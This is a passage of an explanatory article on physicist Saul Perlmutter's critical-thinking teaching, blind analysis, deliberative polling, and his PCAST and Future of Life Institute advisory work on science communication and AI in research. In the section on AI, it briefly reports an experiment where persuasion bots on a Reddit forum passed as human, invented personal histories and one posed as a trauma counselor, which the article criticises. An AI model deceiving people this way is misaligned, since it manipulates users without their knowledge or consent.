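People are good at finding patterns, but they also find them in random events. Seeing a pattern that is not there is a false positive, and missing a real one is a false negative. Guarding against one kind of error usually means accepting more of the other.

Suppose a researcher tests whether 20 foods affect sleep, and none of them does. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

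1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

So the researcher will probably get at least one false positive. A stricter test, with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, cuts that chance to about 2 percent, but it also misses more real effects. If a food has a real effect that averages 2.5σ in a study of this size, the looser test would detect it about 71 percent of the time and the stricter one only about 21 percent.

The better test depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. In the robotic supernova search, an occasional public false alarm was acceptable because a late discovery would have meant missing the early light of an explosion. Anyone claiming to have overturned a law of physics should use a much stricter test.

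### Blind analysis

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to judge opposing evidence more harshly. Perlmutter told Galvin that particle physicists found a form of it in their own measurements. They searched for bugs while a result looked wrong and stopped when it looked right, so the remaining errors tended to favor the expected answer.

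Blind analysis hides the result until researchers have finished searching for errors, so the result can't influence when they stop. In a 2015 article in *Nature*, MacCoun and Perlmutter urged more fields to adopt it. One method is to have a computer add a secret number to every result.

For example, suppose earlier experiments put the lifetime of a particle at 10.0 nanoseconds, and a new team can measure it to within 0.2. Its first analysis gives 10.6. Unknown to the team, a clock fault has added 0.4 and a background correction has wrongly removed 0.5. The computer's secret number is −3.7.

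| Stage | Result without blinding | Result the blinded team sees |
|---|---:|---:|
| First analysis | 10.6 | 6.9 |
| After fixing the clock | 10.2 | 6.5 |
| After fixing the background | 10.7 | 7.0 |

An unblinded team is tempted to stop at 10.2 because it agrees with the earlier experiments. The blinded team can see that fixing the clock lowered its result by 0.4, but not whether this brought it closer to 10.0, so it has no reason to stop before finishing its checks. It then agrees to make no more changes, removes the secret number and gets 10.7. This differs from 10.0 by 3.5 times the measurement error, a disagreement the unblinded team would have missed by stopping at 10.2.

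The method works only if the team keeps looking for the second error. It cannot reveal a fault nobody thinks to check for, and it fails if people adjust the analysis after they see the answer.

The supernova team did not use blind analysis in 1997. Its members could see the result as they analyzed the data, and Perlmutter told Inner Cosmos that it took them seven or eight months of checking to believe it. Surprising results usually get that kind of checking, so blind analysis is most useful for unsurprising ones, which might otherwise get much less.

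In Re:Thinking's *Life, the universe, and everything with Nobel laureate physicist Saul Perlmutter* (2022), Perlmutter also suggests a version for everyday life, which he compares to having one child cut a cake and the other choose a piece. The first child cuts fairly because they don't know which piece they will get. An adult making a decision can imagine wanting the opposite outcome and ask what evidence they would then look for.

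### Deliberative polling

Better reasoning about facts does not settle what people should want. Perlmutter told Galvin that values, fears and goals ultimately drive decisions, and that a course on rational thinking has to make room for them. This applies even to his own example of the debt ceiling, whose right level he described to Inner Cosmos as an unemotional question of what works best. Economists can estimate what a given limit would do, but people also disagree about how much the government should spend and who should pay for it.

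Perlmutter recommends deliberative polling as a way to join facts with values. The organizers choose a random sample of the public. The participants discuss the issue and write down the questions they cannot answer. They put these to a panel of experts, who supply the facts and may disagree with one another, and then return to the discussion. After many hours of this, they give their views. Because the sample represents the public, its conclusions should show what the public would want if it were well informed.

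Perlmutter says that people in these groups identify with each other quickly and become less attached to their political side, though he adds that this does not always work. The sample may be skewed, because people can decline an invitation and those who accept may be more interested in politics or have more free time. Whoever picks the experts can also tilt the discussion. Even a perfectly random sample of 200 people has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so it cannot settle a close question.

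Perlmutter would like schools to have deliberation societies alongside debating societies. Students in a deliberation society would try to reach an answer together, rather than defend a position whatever they hear, as debaters have to.

### Does the training work?

In the abstract for a 2023 talk, Perlmutter wrote that this teaching could be "one of our most reasonable defenses" against misinformation (Bay Area Science, 2023). There appears to be no published evaluation of the course that would support this. Yin calls the course successful but gives no measurements. Its popularity with students and other universities shows that people value it, but not that they reason better afterwards.

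Studies of similar courses are mildly encouraging. *Redesigning a General Education Science Course to Promote Critical Thinking* (2015) tested students before and after a course that covered logical fallacies, pseudoscience and the supposed link between vaccines and autism. Their critical thinking improved significantly, and they became more willing to engage with theories such as evolution, while students in a traditional science course did not improve. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the course from differences between the two groups of students. CIC's *Digest No. 07* (2020), a research summary for college leaders, concludes that students need explicit teaching to tell science from nonsense and do not learn this from research methods courses, which supports Perlmutter's reason for creating the course.

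It is harder to tell whether students use the skills outside the classroom. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, to problems much like the ones a student practiced on, from far transfer, to unfamiliar ones. Learning and the Brain's *Thinking Critically About Critical Thinking* discusses a study in which college students learned to spot four reasoning errors. The problems on the final test were new but built much like the examples from class, so the study showed only near transfer. It also covered one course with one teacher, and its effects were suspiciously large.

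Perlmutter wants people to use these ideas in politics, medicine and business, which requires far transfer. Far transfer is difficult partly because spotting an error often takes knowledge of the subject. A student may understand false positives and still not know that a particular medical test produces many of them. The need for subject knowledge also counts against his suggestion on Inner Cosmos that schools give up some physics, chemistry and biology to make room for scientific thinking.

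Perlmutter partly concedes the point. He said on Re:Thinking that the professors still make every error they teach about. The aim is to surround people with others who know the same ideas and can catch their mistakes. This is reasonable, because people notice others' biases more easily than their own. Testing students one at a time would then miss the main benefit, so researchers would need to compare the decisions of groups who had and had not taken the course. Until someone does, the case for the course rests on how well these habits have served scientists, who also have years of training in their subject and rivals eager to prove them wrong.

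### AI, learning and judgment

In July 2024 Perlmutter told a meeting of Nobel laureates in Lindau, Germany, that he gave students essays written by ChatGPT and asked them to find where the reasoning fell short of scientific thinking. AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics, so students who try the exercise with a current model will probably find fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones will be harder to see.

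On December 24, 2025, Perlmutter appeared on *In Good Company*, the podcast of Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Business Insider's *A Nobel Prize-winning physicist explains how to use AI* reports that he considers the biggest danger psychological, because AI can make people think they understand something when they do not. Students may then rely on it before they can do the work themselves. This warning depends less on how good the models are than his earlier one did. A better model could make the problem worse, since its answers give students less reason to stop and check.

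Perlmutter also said that AI tends to be overconfident, and that people may accept an answer because it appears in type on a screen. Khan (2025) reports in *Nobel Laureate Discusses Artificial Intelligence's Role in Critical Thinking Education* that he briefly compared worries about AI with earlier ones about calculators. He asks his students to work out how AI could help them apply each of the course's concepts, by then 24, in daily life, and how each concept could help them notice when AI is misleading them. He uses AI himself, and told Galvin that it helps him write programs in computer languages he would otherwise not have bothered with.

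Perlmutter is more hopeful about AI as a partner in an argument. On Inner Cosmos, he described a study in which believers in false conspiracy theories became more willing to consider that they might be wrong after a few short exchanges with a chatbot. He thinks it helped that the conversation was calm and nobody's pride was at stake, so he wants chatbots to remain clearly not human.

The program's host, the neuroscientist David Eagleman, offered a second example. Swiss researchers had released bots on a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds, and the bots did six times better than humans. Perlmutter asked whether the bots had used a distorted selection of facts. Eagleman said they apparently had not, and Perlmutter concluded that the bots were helping people "touch reality". The experiment is a poor example of that, because the bots passed as human and invented personal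 histories. One posed as a trauma counselor, and the researchers had not told the forum's users about any of the bots.

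## Advising government and AI organizations, 2014 to 2026

Perlmutter's earliest known tie to an AI organization was a seat on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute. The cosmologist Max Tegmark and four others founded the nonprofit in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially advanced AI.

The dates of his term are uncertain. In the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), Tegmark called Stephen Hawking a founding member of the advisory board, so the board goes back to the institute's early days. An old copy of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* lists Perlmutter among the board's 14 members as of 2017, and the article still listed him in March 2022. Wikipedia can be slow to record departures, so he may have left before then. By late 2026 the institute's *Our people* page listed directors and staff but no scientific advisers.

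It is also unclear what the seat involved. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) describes public work by two board members. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson organized an open letter about AI's effect on the economy, and Hawking explained the movement's goals at a Google conference. The report does not mention Perlmutter, and the institute's profile of him gives neither dates nor duties. The actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman were also on the board, so the board probably existed partly to attract attention to the institute's work.

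In March 2023 the institute called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Perlmutter may no longer have been on its board by then, and a seat on the board is not evidence that he agreed.

### How PCAST works

Perlmutter's government advisory work is much better documented. In September 2021 President Biden appointed him to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of experts from universities, companies and nonprofits. It had 28 members in 2023.

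A few members form a working group, study a question, consult outside experts and draft a report or letter. The full council then discusses the draft and votes on it in public. Federal agencies do not review or approve the text, which protects the council's independence but also means that no agency has agreed to follow its recommendations. The president can ignore the advice, and anything that needs new money usually depends on Congress.

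Perlmutter served until the administration ended in January 2025. President Trump set up a new council that month, so biographies that still list Perlmutter as a member are out of date.

### The letter on public engagement

Perlmutter led PCAST's working group on science communication, a subject close to his teaching, with Vicki Sato, a retired Harvard Business School professor, and Phil Venables, the chief information security officer of Google Cloud. The group consulted experts on public opinion and online misinformation, and Art O'Leary of Ireland's Electoral Commission. It concluded that better explanations from scientists would not be enough and that agencies needed to listen more.

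One of its examples was a dispute over recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 the city asked a panel of residents who were not experts in the field to study whether Harvard and MIT should go ahead with experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The panel questioned scientists on both sides for months, then approved the research with extra safety rules. This was similar to deliberative polling, except that the city chose the panel instead of drawing a random sample.

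The letter made two recommendations:

- Federal agencies should make science communication and public engagement a core part of their mission, and include engagement experts when senior officials develop policy.
- The government should create an office of specialists to help agencies consult the public and communicate about science.

Perlmutter presented the draft recommendations to the council on July 27, 2023. PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023) records his answers to objections from people who had read the draft. One suggestion was to say that engagement experts should "have input to" policy development rather than be "included in" it. Perlmutter said the group kept the stronger wording because it wanted agencies to move from one-way communication to real participation.

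Another concern was that a new office would take resources from the agencies' own efforts. Perlmutter replied that the office would add to those efforts, and that agencies struggling to find engagement experts could eventually recruit them from it. The group's two models were the U.S. Digital Service and 18F, federal teams that helped agencies improve their technology.

The case for specialists rested partly on the Paperwork Reduction Act, which generally requires agencies to get approval before asking ten or more people the same questions. Even a small survey can therefore require expertise that a research agency lacks. Perlmutter said researchers had also learned more about working with statistically representative groups, which deliberative polling depends on.

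William Press, a computational scientist on the council, asked what would stop an administration from using the office to miscommunicate science or to steer consultations toward an outcome it had already chosen. Sato hoped the office would be a neutral center that could survive changes of government. Perlmutter said the group had designed it to listen more than to speak. Neither answer fully dealt with the problem, because an administration could still choose whom to consult or publish only the answers it liked. Preventing this would have required a specific safeguard, such as a rule that the office publish its methods and full results.

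Paula Hammond, a chemical engineer at MIT, asked how agencies could correct misinformation without losing a community's trust. Perlmutter said that people are more willing to change their minds if they are already in a conversation when someone tells them they are wrong. On this view, agencies need to start talking with a community before an emergency.

The council unanimously approved the letter and sent it to Biden on August 29. The letter also warned of low trust in institutions among marginalized racial and ethnic groups, younger people, and people with less education or income (McKenzie, 2023, *PCAST Urges Science Agencies to Step Up Public Engagement*).

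Perlmutter listed the government's responses in *Advancing Public Engagement with the Sciences* (2024), PCAST slides for a panel of particle physicists that May. The General Services Administration, which runs many of the government's shared services, had brought together representatives of 16 agencies to discuss public engagement. The Office of Management and Budget had asked for comments on a federal framework for public participation. The two bodies were also running a competition for evidence about what works.

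According to the slides, the letter inspired the 16-agency meeting. Its influence on the other two is harder to judge, because the White House had presented the letter as an addition to engagement work Biden had already ordered. The list did not include the new office, the more concrete of the two recommendations.

In January 2025 Trump turned the U.S. Digital Service, a model for that office, into the U.S. DOGE Service, the home of the administration's cost-cutting effort. That March the government closed 18F, another model. Even if Biden had created the office, it might well have been repurposed or closed too.

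### The report on AI in research

In an October 2023 executive order on AI, Biden asked PCAST how the technology could help research on major social and global problems. Other bodies were to cover jobs, national security and education. Perlmutter joined a ten-member working group led by Laura Greene, a physicist at Florida State University, and the mathematician Terence Tao. The published record does not show which parts of the group's work Perlmutter wrote.

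The group expected AI to help scientists find promising drugs and materials, run faster simulations and analyze new kinds of data. In cosmology, it expected quick simulations to let researchers test many more hypotheses about the universe. PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024) made five recommendations:

1. Expand and fully fund the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot that gives researchers access to computing power, data and AI models.
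2. Give approved researchers secure access to more federal data, and release carefully anonymized versions.
3. Support AI research that brings together universities, companies, national laboratories and federal agencies.
4. Make responsible and transparent use of AI part of every stage of research.
5. Encourage new ways of working with AI, and give scientists more credit for contributions such as building a good data set.

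The fourth recommendation included a proposal that researchers submit plans for responsible AI use, which would address the risks and describe how people would supervise any automated process. To limit the paperwork, agencies would list the main risks and supply model procedures for handling them. A team using AI to pick supernovae out of telescope images, for example, might promise to have people check a random sample of the images the AI rejected.

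It is not entirely clear how firmly the council meant this. In the report, it asked agencies to "consider" changing their guidelines to require such plans, but according to the slides PCAST members saw before voting, agencies should require them.

Half the working group came from industry. William Dally of NVIDIA and Lisa Su of AMD had a commercial interest in the recommendation because their companies sell the chips a larger NAIRR would need. Dally told the council that funding it immediately was critical. The recommendation also had a strong case on other grounds, since NAIRR was then a small pilot running on donated resources and many university researchers could not afford the computing power that companies had.

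The council approved the report unanimously on April 23, 2024. According to the minutes of PCAST's April 2024 meeting, Perlmutter argued during the discussion for teaching people to think clearly. He said AI could leave people "armed but dangerous", able to produce what looks like real analysis but answers the wrong question. Graduate students take years to learn to watch for this kind of mistake. He also thought that AI could translate jargon, which could help researchers work across fields and let people outside science use scientific ideas.

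Press was more optimistic about catching mistakes. He had used a language model to write a program for analyzing census data, then asked it how to check the results for bias, and it wrote a second program for that. He thought AI had an advantage here because it has no pride in its own work. But this kind of check would not catch the mistake that worried Perlmutter, asking the wrong question, because a program can be free of bias and still give a useless answer.

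Greene was skeptical of one of the report's showcase examples. Tao had told the council that AI had predicted millions of new stable materials. Greene replied that nobody in her field, which studies materials such as superconductors, believed Google DeepMind's discoveries would help identify new ones. Tao agreed that laboratory experiments had to settle such questions.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025. This removed the policy that the recommendations were part of, though they had never been binding and were not themselves cancelled. NAIRR survived the change of government, but the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a "lean and sustainable" version, which was less than the full funding PCAST had wanted. It is unclear whether any agency adopted the plans for responsible AI use.

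### A review of computing research

Perlmutter's last documented project for PCAST was a review of the federal program that coordinates research on networking and information technology. He led it with Press, who presented the results on November 1, 2024. According to the minutes of PCAST's November 2024 meeting, the group at first had doubts about a 30-year-old program with no end date, but federal officials who used it persuaded them that it was useful and cheap.

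The program adds up what agencies spend on each area of computing, but its categories were about a decade behind the technology. The group wanted the program to redefine them from scratch and divide each one's spending into four parts: research to advance the technology, research that uses it, new infrastructure, and running existing infrastructure.

Suppose an agency reports spending $100 million on AI, with $10 million going to improving AI, $50 million to using it, $25 million to new computers and $15 million to running old ones. The total is ten times what the agency spends on advancing AI. Perlmutter told the council that policymakers who see money in an area may not realize that it supports existing work and that nothing is moving the field forward.

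The group also advised the program to do more on AI, which it thought might be as important as the internet in the long term. The council approved the review unanimously, less than three months before the administration ended.

### Automation and fail-safes

Perlmutter also worked on the National Academies' guidance for using AI in science. He co-wrote *Protecting scientific integrity in an age of generative AI*, a statement published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2024. His co-authors included Press and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who were both in PCAST's AI working group. The statement recommends that scientists disclose their use of AI, verify its output, label AI-generated data, consider ethics and fairness, and keep monitoring AI's effects with the public's involvement. It also proposes a standing council on the responsible use of AI in science.

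When Galvin asked about his concerns that summer, Perlmutter compared AI to other kinds of automation. Engineers who design a car's brakes plan carefully for failure, and he said people had not always done the same when automating other things. He wanted them to ask how the automation could go wrong, how they would notice, and what would catch the failure.

Car brakes are an example of good answers. A leak can drain the brake fluid, so a warning light comes on when the level is low. Most cars also have two separate hydraulic circuits, so one still works if the other fails.

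The robotic supernova search had similar protections. Repeat pictures and human review caught false alarms, and Kare's fake supernova tested whether the search would miss a real one.

A fail-safe works best when it does not share the weaknesses of the system it protects. Suppose an AI system makes a serious error in one analysis out of 100. If a separate check misses one error in 20, a bad result gets through once every 2,000 analyses. If the check shares many of the system's weaknesses and misses half the errors, one gets through every 200 analyses. Asking a model to review its own work, as Press did, may therefore give less protection than it appears to.

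The comparison with brakes is limited because engineers know most of the ways brakes fail and can test for them. AI can fail in ways nobody has listed, and its wrong answers can look as polished as right ones. Scientists therefore also need a fallback that does not depend on predicting the failure, such as repeating an important result by a different method. Perlmutter was answering a question about AI in science, so his remarks do not show what he thinks about larger dangers, such as people losing control of AI.

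### How long advice takes

Perlmutter told Galvin that working with government always reminds him how hard it is to make progress, because so many parts have to come together. He thinks advice can still make a difference, but that people may take years to absorb it and work out how to use it.

His example was hearing aids. In 2015 an earlier PCAST recommended making basic hearing aids available without a visit to a specialist. Congress passed a law to allow this in 2017, and the Food and Drug Administration finished the rules in 2022, seven years and two changes of president after the recommendation.

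The hearing-aid proposal is an encouraging example, but probably not a typical one. It was for a specific change in regulation, and once Congress wrote it into law, a new president could not simply drop it. The engagement letter recommended changes to how agencies work, which depended much more on the goodwill of whoever was in office. Of Perlmutter's PCAST projects, the expansion of NAIRR looks most like the hearing-aid case, because it is a specific program that Congress can fund and that both administrations have supported.

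Perlmutter told Galvin that scientists should explain how they reached an answer instead of simply announcing it, and should spend time with the public before taking ideas to legislators. He does not expect politicians to lead, because a member of Congress takes a risk by supporting an idea that goes against their party.

There is little public record of Perlmutter advising governments or AI organizations since January 2025. His documented comments on AI since then mostly concern how it affects people's learning and judgment.
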